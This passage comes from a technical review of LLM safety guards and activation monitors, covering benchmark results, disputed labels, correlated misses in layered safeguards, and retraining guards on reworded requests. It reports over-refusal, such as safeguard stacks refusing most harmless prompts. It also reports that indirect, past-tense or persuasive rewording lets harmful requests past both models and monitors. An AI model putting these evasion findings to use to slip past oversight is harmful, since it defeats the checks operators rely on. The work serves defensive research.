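| ShieldGemma 9B | 30% | 1% | 2% | 23% | 52% |
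| Azure Content Safety | 13% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

Guards' results differ sharply between code and cybersecurity, even though the two fields share much of their vocabulary. The cybersecurity examples involve familiar threats such as malware and phishing, while the code examples involve insecure programming patterns and biased software, which developers of general guards may never have treated as harms.

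Some of the zeros may reflect correct verdicts under the filter's own policy. A filter built to catch hate and violence, for example, has no rule against insider trading. Requests for help with insider trading would still get through at a bank that relies on this filter, but the bank needs a guard with a policy that covers insider trading, since more training examples for the existing categories wouldn't help.

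High recall can also be misleading. Llama Guard 2 had the highest recall in law, at 86.6%, but its F1 score was only 62.2%. If half of the examples are safe, as the benchmark's design suggests, it must also have flagged about 92% of the safe ones. Across all the guards, missing harm was the more common error. On social media content, precision averaged 70.1% and recall 47.9%.

Performance also varies within a field. For Instagram's policies, the average F1 score was 0.715 on hate speech and 0.273 on misrepresenting one's identity. Newer versions of Llama Guard covered more of these categories, and the family's average F1 score rose from 0.294 for the first version to 0.605 for the fourth. The score on misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692, while the score on hate speech fell from 0.777 to 0.734 between the third and fourth versions. The underlying language models also changed between versions,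 so wider training data is only one possible reason for the gains.

Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, suggest another reason for uneven results. They tested guards on 32,460 human-labelled samples in 15 categories of harm and concluded that different threats need different decision boundaries, which a single model struggles to combine. If so, adding training examples from one category could make a guard worse in another.

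### Biology and hidden hazards

In biology, the text of a request may reveal very little. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) contains 46 tasks that look like normal research but conceal a hazard, usually in an attached data file. Finding the hazard takes extended reasoning and often specialised software. The benchmark pairs these tasks with 61 routine ones adapted from published studies.

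LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, tested six open guards on 73 of these tasks in *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*. Of the tasks, 33 had a concealed hazard and 40 were routine. LatchBio put the data files directly into the prompt, ran each guard three times per task and took the majority verdict.

According to LatchBio, most of the guards did no better than chance. Llama Guard 4 was the most accurate, with 58% of its verdicts correct, and Nemotron the least, with roughly 28%. The 28% figure must be wrong, because LatchBio also reports that Nemotron caught 9% of the hazards and accepted 88% of the routine tasks, which together give an accuracy of about 52%.

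A coin flip is also a low baseline for this set, since a guard that accepted everything would score 55%. Averaging the success rates on hazards and routine tasks is fairer, because accepting everything then scores 50%. By this measure, gpt-oss-safeguard and Nemotron score about 48% and Llama Guard 4 about 60%. Llama Guard 4 caught 76% of the hazards but also blocked 22 of the 40 routine tasks. Qwen3Guard blocked 14 of them, and WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard blocked 11 each.

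Mistral's Shieldstral gives a continuous score, so LatchBio could check whether a different threshold would help. It wouldn't, because the guard scored routine tasks as more dangerous on average than hazardous ones (AUROC 0.41). With so few tasks, a guard that couldn't tell the two apart could also have produced this result.

The guards' reasons were often wrong too. Llama Guard 4 applied its weapons category 34 times to routine research and 3 times to concealed hazards. When it did catch a hazard, it usually labeled the request as code interpreter abuse. LatchBio suspects that scripts and sequence files triggered that label. Among routine tasks, guards most often blocked those that mentioned a well-known disease or hazard, even when the work was defensive.

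These tasks are hard for a text classifier because a guard that can't analyse the data can't find many of the hazards, however well it understands the request. The misses therefore show a lack of biological analysis more than a tendency to be misled by soft wording. Commercial systems also struggled when Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, with the providers' own filters in place. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on tasks with a concealed hazard. Systems that refused more of one kind also refused more of the other (correlation 0.91), which suggests that both refusal rates depended largely on surface wording.

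A hidden purpose can sometimes be detected from the text of a request. *ABC-Bench* (2026) includes a biology task with a deliberately concealed malicious aim, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every sample of it. These models are far more capable than most guards, so the result doesn't show that a small classifier could do the same.

### Disputed labels

When a guard lets through a prompt labelled harmful, it has made a mistake only if the label is right. Some of the prompts that Young labelled harmful are hard to see as harmful, so a guard may be right to let them through. One asks which household chemicals people should never mix. Another comes from a customer who wants a late refund because a grandmother has died. A third asks how an organisation would detect and counter a disinformation campaign.

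Young reports almost perfect agreement between annotators, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so this value shows that the annotators applied the labels consistently, but not that each guard's policy covers the prompts. For example, a guard designed to detect dangerous content isn't necessarily meant to enforce a shop's returns policy.

Labelling errors are unlikely to explain all of Qwen3Guard's fall in recall. It caught about 40 of the 135 prompts, or 30%. If a third of the prompts were mislabelled and the guard had let all of those through, its recall would rise to 44%. To match its 91% recall on the public set, about 91 of its 95 misses would have to be labelling errors.

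Public benchmarks have similar problems. *GLiGuard* reviews some of its own guard's errors and reports questionable labels in both directions. Prompts labelled harmful included one asking how to avoid illegal gambling schemes and one asking for the driving licence number of Frodo Baggins, a fictional character. Others were fragments such as "Yes, that is the one", which annotators had labelled based on a longer conversation that the guard was not given. A request for a hit man, however, was labelled safe.

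*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper by the guard's own developers, reports that the smaller version of the guard missed an average of 9.5% of prompts labelled harmful across seven benchmarks. It also reports that most of the missed prompts were harmless and had been mislabelled. If so, this version's true miss rate on those benchmarks would be below about 5%.

Both sets of developers were judging their own products. Reviewing only a guard's errors also creates a subtler bias. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 prompts labeled harmful are really harmless, and that the guard passes 50 of them and flags the other 50. Reviewers who check only the apparent misses will find the first 50 and clear the guard of those errors. They won't find the other 50, which look like correct detections but are really false flags. A fair review would also sample the verdicts that agree with the labels.

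Many disagreements come from different policies, with no clear mistake on either side. *GLiGuard* reports that ShieldGemma 27B beats Qwen3Guard 8B on OpenAI's moderation dataset, with an F1 of 80.5 to 68.8, but loses on HarmBench, 57.3 to 100. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes the labels in OpenAI's dataset and ToxicChat as much more permissive than those in other datasets, which is one reason for the guard's "controversial" category.

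Even a small change to a labelling rule can alter recall without any change to the guard. Most of the prompts that Harsh and colleagues used have no human label. The researchers labelled a prompt unsafe if an automatic toxicity score was above 0.5, and they also tried other cut-offs:

| Toxicity cut-off for an "unsafe" label | Share of all prompts labelled unsafe | Qwen3Guard's recall | Qwen3Guard's precision |
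|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | 90.6% | 71.2% | 96.5% |
| 0.5 | 54.7% | 84.0% | 68.8% |
| 0.7 | 24.4% | 92.3% | 33.8% |

Qwen3Guard gave the same verdicts each time, but its recall rose by 21 points because the stricter rule removed milder prompts from the unsafe group. The toxicity score also averages each prompt with the text that originally followed it, although the guards judged only the prompts, so a harmless prompt could be labeled unsafe because of the text after it.

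### Judging a request by its answer

One reply to these doubts is to judge a request by the answer it produces. If the protected model's answer gives real help with something harmful, the guard should have flagged the request, however innocent it sounded. This is a good way to check whether a softened request is still dangerous. Karne used it, grading each answer against the original request rather than the softened version.

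The method has two weaknesses. The result depends on the protected model, because a request that gets a harmful answer from one model may get a refusal or a useless reply from another. The method also works best when the grader is told what the person wants. Researchers can supply that information in an experiment because they start from a plainly harmful request, but nobody supplies it in live traffic.

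Dual-use questions make the second weakness serious. A parent and a poisoner could both ask which household chemicals are dangerous together, in the same words, and receive the same answer. A guard that sees only the text must treat them alike. The best it can do is weigh the likely consequences across everyone who sends that question. Let *p* be the share of senders who intend harm, *H* the harm that a flag prevents when the sender is malicious, and *B* the benefit that it destroys when the sender is honest. Flagging does more good than harm if

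$$p\,H>(1-p)\,B,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad p>\frac{B}{B+H}$$

Suppose 1,000 people ask the same question and five of them mean harm, so *p* is 0.5%. If preventing one harmful use is worth 100 times as much as helping one honest person, the guard should flag the question only when *p* is above about 1%, so it should let the question through. If preventing a harmful use is worth 1,000 times as much, the cut-off falls to about 0.1% and the guard should flag the question, which means turning away 995 honest people to stop the five who mean harm. In practice, no one knows these numbers precisely, and people disagree about how to weigh preventing harm against helping honest people.

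The right label can also depend on where the guard is used. Wintermute and colleagues argue that no single pattern of refusals is correct in biology, and that a consumer chatbot should have different standards from a restricted service for verified scientists. They don't treat even their routine tasks as perfectly safe, so refusing one is not automatically an error. Standards can also change over time. When Anthropic relaxed Fable 5's biology rules, the blood-test question became one the classifier should let through.

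## Why a second layer often misses the same requests

Developers often put several safeguards around one model so that one can catch what another lets through. How much a second layer adds depends on whether both fail on the same requests. If each misses 40% of harmful requests and the failures are independent, both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. If the failures coincide completely, both miss 40% and the second layer adds nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula:

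$$P(\text{both miss})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the layers' misses. If each layer misses 40% of harmful requests and the correlation is 0.5, both layers miss 28% of them.

A second layer also adds false positives. If either guard can block a query, two guards that each flag 1% of harmless queries can together block up to 2%. To stay at 1%, the operator has to raise both thresholds, and each guard then misses more harmful requests.

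### Failures that coincide without a common mechanism

Two layers can miss the same requests because some requests are harder to catch. Suppose each layer misses 10% of the easy half of requests and 70% of the hard half, or 40% overall. Even if the layers fail independently within each half, 1% of the easy requests and 49% of the hard ones get past both. That is 25% of all requests, compared with the 16% that would get past both if the layers failed independently across all requests.

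Alotaibi and Ahmed found that safeguards tended to fail on the same requests, mostly because some requests were easier to get answered even without a safeguard. They ran optimised attacks against seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model. One safeguard, a guard model, blocked almost everything. Among the 15 pairs of the other six, failures had an average correlation of 0.585, which fell to 0.171 after controlling for how easily the unprotected model answered each request. Two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model correlated at 0.620, so the shared failures may not be due to similarities between the safeguards. The attack adapted to each safeguard separately, so these correlations show that the same requests tend to be vulnerable, but not whether two layers would miss the same text.

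The full stack also led to more refusals of harmless requests. Of 100 harmless prompts, the unprotected model refused 8. When the safeguards were tested one at a time, 60 of the prompts were refused under at least one of them, and all seven together led to 83 refusals. Some safeguards change how the model generates its reply, and in combination they caused refusals that none caused alone.

Layers of different kinds can share far fewer misses than layers of the same kind. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks on 560 AI agent actions that should be blocked. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of the actions, and 5.2% got past both, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. For one judge and a set of text-matching rules, 1.3% got past both, close to the expected 1.4%.

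### What the protected model answers

The protected model is itself a layer, because it refuses many harmful requests. A guard adds little when it flags a request the model would have refused anyway. Karne therefore sent the indirect, direct and blunt versions of the 647 requests to Gemma-4-31B, an open Google model, eight times each. A request counted as answered if at least one of the eight replies gave the harmful help.

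Gemma answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. For 344 requests, it refused the blunt version all eight times but answered a softer version. The softer wording usually still led to a harmful answer. For 297 of the 344 requests (86%), two automatic graders both rated at least one answer harmful as a response to the original request. Two human annotators judged nearly all of a sample of 200 answers harmful.

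Counting any success in several attempts, as in the 1,000-question test on GPT-4o, overstates how often the model would comply with someone who asks once. But a user can resend the same text, and a guard that passed it the first time will usually pass it again.

The pattern isn't specific to Gemma. Qwen3-32B answered 27 of the blunt requests and 482 of the indirect ones.

### Recall on answered requests

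Karne's main measure is recall on answered requests, the share of the requests the protected model answers that a guard flags. Dividing recall on refused requests by this number shows how far the guard's catches are concentrated where the model needs less help:

$$R_{\text{ans}}=\frac{\#\{\text{answered and flagged}\}}{\#\{\text{answered}\}},\qquad \text{ratio}=\frac{R_{\text{ref}}}{R_{\text{ans}}}$$

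Karne tested the four text guards alongside three monitors that read Gemma's activations. Of the monitors, the linear probe reads the last token of the request, while the attention probe learns which tokens to weight. The third, Latent Guard, checks whether the activations are closer to the average for 100 harmful prompts or for 100 harmless ones. All seven ran at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Monitor | Recall, refused indirect requests | Recall, answered indirect requests | Ratio | Passed, of the 344 |
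|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 6.4 | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 2.1 | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 1.4 | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 1.1 | 153 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 3.2 | 270 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 3.2 | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 2.8 | 261 |

The last column counts requests that the monitor missed in a version that Gemma answered.

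Ranking monitors by ordinary recall can put them in the wrong order. The attention probe flagged 45% of all indirect requests and Qwen3Guard flagged 40%, but the probe caught fewer of the ones Gemma answered.

The ratio also reflects how much a monitor's misses overlap with the model's. Gemma answered 53% of the indirect requests, and the attention probe missed 55%. If those failures were independent, 29% of requests would get past both, but about 41% did. For gpt-oss-safeguard, the expected share was 22% and the actual share was about 24%, so there was little overlap. Its misses overlapped more with Gemma's on direct wording, where it caught 78% of the requests Gemma refused and 39% of those Gemma answered.

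One objection is that Gemma may answer the milder requests while the monitors flag the more severe ones. Karne checked eight categories of harm separately, and the ratio pooled over the four text guards was above 1 in every category (1.13 to 1.88). Severity could still vary within a category. The 344 requests are better evidence that wording matters, because there Karne compares different versions of the same request.

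### Stacking monitors within a fixed budget

Karne then tested all 21 pairs of monitors, flagging a request if either monitor flagged it. With each monitor at its own 1% threshold, the best pair was WildGuard with gpt-oss-safeguard, which let through 108 of the 344 requests. But this pair flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts, and gpt-oss-safeguard alone lets through only 116 requests when it flags the same share of harmless prompts.

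When the pair had to stay within 1%, it passed 163 requests, compared with 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard alone. The two are about level, since gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts vary between runs and another table in the paper gives 162 for it. No other pair did better under this rule, and all seven monitors together passed 184.

Karne's explanation is that the monitors miss the same requests, and their misses do overlap somewhat. At the separate 1% thresholds, 108 requests got through, compared with about 80 if the monitors had failed independently. Under the shared 1% budget, 15 of the 21 pairs also missed more requests together than they would have if their failures were independent.

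But the higher thresholds account for most of the loss. If WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard may each flag only 0.5% of harmless prompts, they pass 221 and 238 requests. Even with independent failures, the pair would then pass

$$344\times\frac{221}{344}\times\frac{238}{344}\approx 153$$

requests, the same number as gpt-oss-safeguard alone at 1%. Splitting a small false-positive budget would therefore have cancelled the benefit of this pair even without any overlap.

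Averaging the two monitors' rankings uses the budget better because it can flag requests that both rank as somewhat suspicious. WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard together let through 133 requests, and Karne notes that no other averaged pair beat the best single monitor. That monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, is hard to beat because it has 120 billion parameters and reasons before each verdict. Averaging beat the better monitor in seven of the 21 pairs. For example, Qwen3Guard and the linear probe let through 225 requests together, compared with 245 and 270 separately. Similarly, Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe combined with a small text classifier detected jailbreaks better than either did alone.

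A cascade can't catch harmful requests that its first stage misses. If the first stage flags 90% of harmful requests and the second flags 80% of those, the system catches 72%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of their known attacks.

### Do the model and its monitors use the same cue?

Karne proposes that the protected model and its monitors both take blunt wording as a sign of harm. Softer wording would then make the model more likely to answer and the monitors less likely to flag the request.

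Gemma's activations fit this account. Its average harm reading was 4.8 standard deviations above that of harmless prompts for blunt requests, but only 2.1 above for indirect ones. Latent Guard in effect applies a threshold to this reading, and at a 1% false-positive rate the threshold is also 2.1. The indirect requests that Gemma refused averaged 3.1, and those it answered averaged 1.2. The evidence is weaker for Gemma than for Qwen3Guard, however, because Karne's steering test directly changed Qwen3Guard's verdicts and there was no such test on Gemma. The lower reading may therefore accompany Gemma's answers without causing them.

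Mishra and colleagues tested monitors on 15 models and found that this explanation holds for some of them but not others. They treated each model's refusal as a detector. On their reworded prompts, the median model refused 32% of the harmful ones and 4.5% of the harmless ones. They then set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused:

| Detector | Harmful prompts caught, median |
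|---|---:|
| Latent Guard, reading the end of the user's message | 23% |
| Classifier that counts words and word pairs | 24% |
| The model's own refusal | 32% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% |
| Latent Guard, reading just before the reply | 44% |

Latent Guard did best when it read activations just before the reply, but there it was mostly reading the model's decision to refuse. Mishra and colleagues showed this using prompts that one model refused and another answered. For models *A* and *B*, they computed

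$$\Pi_{AB}=\pi_{AB}+\pi_{BA}-1$$

where $\pi_{AB}$ is the AUROC with which the monitor built on *A* predicts *A*'s refusals on these prompts, and $\pi_{BA}$ is the same for *B*. Every prompt that *A* refused is one that *B* answered. If the two monitors gave identical scores, any success in predicting one model's refusals would be an equal failure for the other, and Π would be 0. A positive value means that each monitor follows its own model.

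The median Π for Latent Guard was 0.05 at the end of the user's message and 0.42 just before the reply. The model's probability of opening with a refusal scored 0.49. Every activation monitor that clearly beat the model's refusal also tracked the model's decisions, with Π of at least 0.25.

Mishra and colleagues conclude that Karne's wording explanation fits monitors that read the end of the user's message. A monitor that reads just before the reply shares the model's blind spots because it reads the model's decision. Karne's linear probe and Latent Guard both read the end of the message, so the wording explanation can still apply to them. Karne also tried a linear probe just before the reply. Its ratio was 3.8, compared with 3.2 for the main probe, but the uncertainty ranges overlap.

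In Mishra and colleagues' test, Llama Guard 3 was 4.2 times as likely to catch harmful prompts the model refused as ones it answered. Llama Guard 3 doesn't receive the model's activations, so copying the model's decision can't fully explain the misses they share. Something about the requests themselves must affect both systems, whether blunt wording, general difficulty or a combination of the two.

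The labels behind these results are rough. Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained certain phrases. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts that had been counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals that used different phrases. Their ratios are therefore not directly comparable with Karne's, which come from judging the content of each reply.

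### Layers with better judgment or more to read

A separate monitor can catch many of the harmful prompts that the model answers. Mishra and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial classifier that checks each prompt against a written definition of harm. At the same false-alarm rate as the model's refusals, Jev caught 67% of all harmful prompts and 52% of those that the phrase-matching rule counted as answered. Llama Guard 3 caught 19% of that second group. Jev's developer hasn't published the classifier's size or training data, so it's unclear why Jev did better.

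Another option is to let the second layer read the model's reply. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open models. Of these prompts, 53% were labeled malicious, but only 509 (8.5%) drew a harmful reply from any model, and only 18 drew one from all seven. Because models differ in which prompts they answer harmfully, recall on answered requests has to be measured again for each protected model.

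Five classifiers were then trained on prompts with their replies. The best, a version of Llama Guard 3, scored 0.885 on the area under the precision-recall curve with the reply and 0.052 without it. This gap is exaggerated because the classifier had been trained to use replies. The other four, also trained with replies, scored between 0.38 and 0.51 on prompts alone and between 0.65 and 0.71 with replies. About a third of the reply gave most of the benefit, so a system could stop a harmful answer before the model finishes it.

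The experiment did not vary how explicit the requests were. A guard that checks replies should help with an indirect request if the answer states the harmful content openly, but it may miss an answer that is as indirect as the request.

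## What training on wider data fixes and what it costs

If a second guard tends to miss the same requests as the first, retraining the first may be better than adding the second. Adding the missed wordings to its training data works very well for those wordings but much less reliably for others. It also usually causes more false flags on harmless queries, and how many depends largely on which harmless examples the training data includes.

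### The past-tense patch

In 2024, Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried the simplest version of this remedy on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had given harmful answers to 74% of requests rewritten in the past tense. They made 394 past-tense questions from 50 harmful requests, paired each question with a refusal, and fine-tuned the model on the pairs. They then tested it on 50 other requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo is the kind of model a guard protects, rather than a guard, but it had to learn a similar distinction.

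They kept the 394 refusals fixed and mixed them with different amounts of ordinary conversation. The counts of ordinary conversations below follow from the published proportions:

| Share of refusals in the training data | Ordinary conversations, roughly | Attack success rate, past tense | Borderline harmless requests refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No fine-tuning | – | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
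| 5% | 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 900 | 0% | 61% |

With refusals at 5% of the data, the attack stopped working, but the model refused 22% of borderline harmless requests, up from 3%. The refusals themselves were the same in every mix, so the rise from 6% to 61% comes from having fewer ordinary conversations beside them. (Zero successes on 50 requests is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.)

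The researchers tested the fine-tuned models only on requests in the present and past tense. Their results show that a developer can close a known gap, but not whether the model would handle other unexpected wordings any better.

### Retraining Qwen3Guard on reworded requests

Karne tested something closer to that. Each of the 647 harmful requests already had indirect, direct and blunt versions, which Karne calls an explicitness ladder. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the other 197, so no version of a test request appeared in the training data. The training sets differed in which versions of the harmful requests and which harmless prompts they included.

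Karne then reset each guard's threshold to flag 1% of the usual WildChat prompts and ran four main tests:

- **Indirect requests:** 105 held-out requests that Gemma had answered in their indirect version.
- **Indirect harmless prompts:** 2,000 harmless WildChat prompts, rewritten in indirect wording.
- **Alarming words:** the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.
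- **Outside benchmarks:** 24 sets of harmful requests, 21 of them from SORRY-Bench, which puts the same requests into slang, other languages, ciphers, persuasive arguments and so on.

The table gives averages over three training runs. The first column of results and the last two show recall, and the middle two show false-positive rates.

| Training data | Indirect requests | Indirect harmless prompts | XSTest | All 24 benchmarks | Persuasion sets only |
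|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (untouched guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% | 8% |
| Harmful requests in original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% | 12% |
| Harmful ladders | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% | 58% |
| Harmful and harmless ladders | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% | 36% |
| Original wording plus OR-Bench | 4% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 33% | 0% |
| Both ladders plus OR-Bench | 91% | 2.1% | 8.3% | 44% | 4% |
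| Both ladders, matched negatives and distillation | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% | 23% |

Training the guard on the 450 requests in their original benchmark wording, along with ordinary WildChat prompts, raised its recall on indirect requests from 24% to 42% but barely helped on the outside benchmarks. It also made the guard flag 13.7% of XSTest prompts, because alarming words in the training data appeared mostly in harmful requests.

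**Harmful ladders.** Training the guard on all three versions of each harmful request, instead of only the original, raised recall to 98% and recall on the outside benchmarks by 20 points. But the guard then flagged 16% of harmless prompts in indirect wording, compared with under 1% of the same prompts in their original wording. It had apparently learned to treat indirect wording itself as a sign of harm.

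Karne then rewrote 450 harmless WildChat prompts at the same three levels and used these as the harmless examples. False flags on indirect harmless prompts fell from 16.1% to 1.1%, but recall also fell by nine points on both the indirect harmful requests and the outside benchmarks. The same language model rewrote the harmful and harmless prompts, because its writing style could otherwise have given away the label.

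About half of the 11-point gain that remained on the outside benchmarks comes from the five persuasion sets, where recall rose from 8% to 36%. Persuasive framings resemble the ladders' indirect versions, so the gain did transfer, but to fairly similar requests.

A natural way to reduce false flags is to train on hard negatives, harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Karne added 1,350 of them from OR-Bench to the training data for the guard trained on both ladders. XSTest false flags fell by only one point, and the guard lost its entire gain on the outside benchmarks. When Karne added the same prompts to the training set with original wording, recall on indirect requests fell to 4%.

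A developer could easily miss the damage in the first of these cases. With OR-Bench added to both ladders, the guard caught 91% of the held-out indirect requests, slightly more than before. Only a test on other people's benchmarks showed that it had nearly stopped catching persuasion attacks.

### A style that appears under one label

Karne's explanation is that any style of wording that appears under only one label becomes a shortcut. A simplified calculation shows why. If a guard weighed a style as evidence in the way that its training data justify, the style would shift the log-odds of harm by

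$$\log\frac{P(\text{style}\mid\text{harmful})}{P(\text{style}\mid\text{harmless})}$$

A style that is equally common on both sides contributes log 1 = 0, so the guard has to look at something else. The shares below follow from the composition of Karne's training sets:

| Training data and style | Share of harmful examples | Share of harmless examples | What the style predicts |
|---|---:|---:|---|
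| Harmful ladders: indirect wording | One third | Few | Harm |
| Both ladders: indirect wording | One third | One third | Nothing |
| Original wording plus OR-Bench: OR-Bench's style | Few | At least half | Harmlessness |
| Both ladders plus OR-Bench: OR-Bench's style | Few | At least half | Harmlessness |

OR-Bench prompts are indirect and close to harmful subjects, but are always labeled "safe". According to Karne, persuasion attacks and many jailbreaks use a similar style, so the guard became less likely to flag them too. The last row also suggests why the guard kept its recall on the held-out ladders. Its training data included the ladders' indirect style under both labels, and the guard could apparently distinguish that style from OR-Bench's.

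A real network does not add up evidence this simply, and Karne did not vary the shares step by step. But the account fits the results, since one-sided data made the guard flag too much in one case and too little in another.

It also suggests how to treat alarming words. Karne took 450 safe requests that contain such words, rewrote them at all three levels of explicitness and added them to both existing ladders. This lowered the XSTest false-positive rate from 9.4% to 6.8%. Adding a distillation term lowered it further, to 4.8%. For training example *i*, the loss is then

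$$\mathcal{L}_i=-\log p(y_i\mid x_i)+w\,\mathbf{1}[x_i\text{ is harmless}]\sum_k s_k\log\frac{s_k}{t_k}$$

The first part is the ordinary penalty for a wrong label. In the second, *s* and *t* are the probabilities that the fine-tuned and the original guard assign to each possible verdict *k*, and *w* sets how much the difference between them counts. The second part penalizes the fine-tuned guard for departing from the original guard's probabilities on harmless examples, but not on harmful ones.

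On XSTest's 250 prompts, the drop from 6.8% to 4.8% is about five prompts, well within the margin of error. The drop from 9.4% to 4.8% is better supported, particularly because it holds at other thresholds. The tradeoff was that recall on the persuasion sets fell from 36% to 23%.

The matched prompts can't replace ordinary ones. When Karne used only the ladder with alarming words as harmless examples, the guard scored 7% to 11% of ordinary WildChat prompts near 1. Karne had to raise the threshold to 0.9995 to keep false flags at 1%, and recall on indirect requests fell to 40%. An earlier attempt that used harmless prompts from another collection, OpenAssistant, had a similar problem. The harmless half of the training data evidently has to resemble the traffic used to set the threshold.

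### Retraining or a lower threshold?

Some of these gains are also available without any training, because an operator can lower the threshold of the untouched guard and accept more false flags:

| Guard | False-positive rate, ordinary prompts | Recall, indirect requests | Recall, 24 benchmarks | False-positive rate, XSTest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Untouched | 1% | 24% | 44% | 0.4% |
| Untouched | 2% | 45% | 53% | 1.6% |
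| Untouched | 5% | 62% | 62% | 8.0% |
| Both ladders | 1% | 89% | 55% | 9.4% |
| Both ladders | 2% | 95% | 64% | 16.3% |
| Matched negatives and distillation | 1% | 88% | 52% | 4.8% |

For indirect requests, retraining clearly works better than changing the flagging threshold. On the outside benchmarks, though, training on both ladders helps about as much as letting the original guard flag 2% of ordinary prompts instead of 1%, and at that setting the original guard makes far fewer mistakes on XSTest than the retrained one. An operator who can tolerate flagging that extra 1% can get most of the wider benefit by changing only the threshold.

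Karne repeated the main steps on Llama Guard 3, where both the benefits and the drawbacks were larger. Training on harmful ladders raised the model's recall on indirect requests from 5% to 99%, but it then flagged 38% of indirect harmless prompts. Training on both harmful and harmless ladders cut that to 1.3% and lowered recall to 91%. The model still flagged 30% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, or 13% after matched negatives and distillation.

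Training on both ladders also changed the harm reading inside Qwen3Guard. In the unmodified guard, the harm reading was 0.72 standard deviations lower for indirect requests that Gemma answered than for those it refused. Training on both ladders shrank this gap to 0.12, while training on the original wording widened it to 1.20. Some of these requests were in the training set, so the results overstate how far the change carries over to new requests.

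### Teaching a guard to agree with itself

Ladders need labelled requests. Pinneri and Louizos trained the same six guards whose verdicts had flipped on paraphrased replies, and their method uses no labels at all. It takes a reply and its paraphrases, picks one target score for the whole set and moves every score towards it. The loss is the average distance from the target:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|p_i-\hat p|$$

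Here *p*ᵢ is the safety score of paraphrase *i*, with 1 meaning safe, and *p̂* is the target. The result depends on how the method chooses *p̂*.

Guards trained towards the mean, the obvious choice, gave more and more replies a high safety score, until none remained in the "confidently unsafe" group. These guards were consistent because they passed nearly everything, and their accuracy fell on BeaverTails, a benchmark with human labels. Training towards the median had a similar effect on accuracy.

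Pinneri and Louizos therefore look at which way the scores lean. They convert each score to log-odds, *z* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and compute Bowley's skewness from the quartiles:

$$B=\frac{Q_3+Q_1-2Q_2}{Q_3-Q_1}$$

The target is the 25th percentile if a few scores are much higher than the rest (right skew) and the 75th if a few are much lower. For a roughly symmetric set, it is the 40th, which is slightly cautious.

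Suppose a guard gives five phrasings of one hateful reply these scores:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Safety score | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Log-odds | −1.39 | −0.85 | −0.41 | 1.39 | 2.94 |

The quartiles are the second, third and fourth values, so

$$B=\frac{1.39-0.85+0.81}{1.39+0.85}\approx 0.60$$

This is a clear skew to the right, so the target is the 25th percentile, 0.30. Training pulls the scores of 0.80 and 0.95 down towards 0.30, and the guard learns to flag all five phrasings. Training towards the mean of 0.53, which is just above the border of 0.5, would have taught the guard to pass all five.

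The rule can also work against safety, because without labels the method can only bring a guard's verdicts into line with its own majority verdict. In the mirror-image case, the scores are 0.05, 0.20, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, so the skew is to the left and the target is 0.70. If the reply is hateful, the guard classified the first two phrasings correctly and the other three incorrectly, and training pushes it to misclassify all five.

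Training reduced the label flip rate, averaged over the three confidence groups, from between 28% and 51% to between 7% and 25%. Accuracy on BeaverTails rose by one to three percentage points for five of the guards and fell by 0.1 points for the sixth. But the smaller ShieldGemma, which ended up with the lowest flip rate, classified only 49% of BeaverTails correctly.

To see whether the effect carried over, Pinneri and Louizos restyled replies as Shakespearean English, legal prose, melodrama and pirate talk, none of which they had used in training. Flip rates fell in 14 of 18 comparisons and rose in four:

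| Guard | Verdict on the original reply | Flip rate before training | After |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Confidently safe | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Confidently safe | 13.3% | 17.0% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | Confidently safe | 18.9% | 26.9% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | Ambiguous | 68.9% | 72.0% |

Three of the four increases are in replies the guard had confidently rated safe, where a flip means the reply gets flagged. Flips from confidently unsafe to safe became rarer for all six guards, in one case falling from 85% to 27%. Even this comparison is approximate, because training changes the scores and therefore which replies fall into each group.

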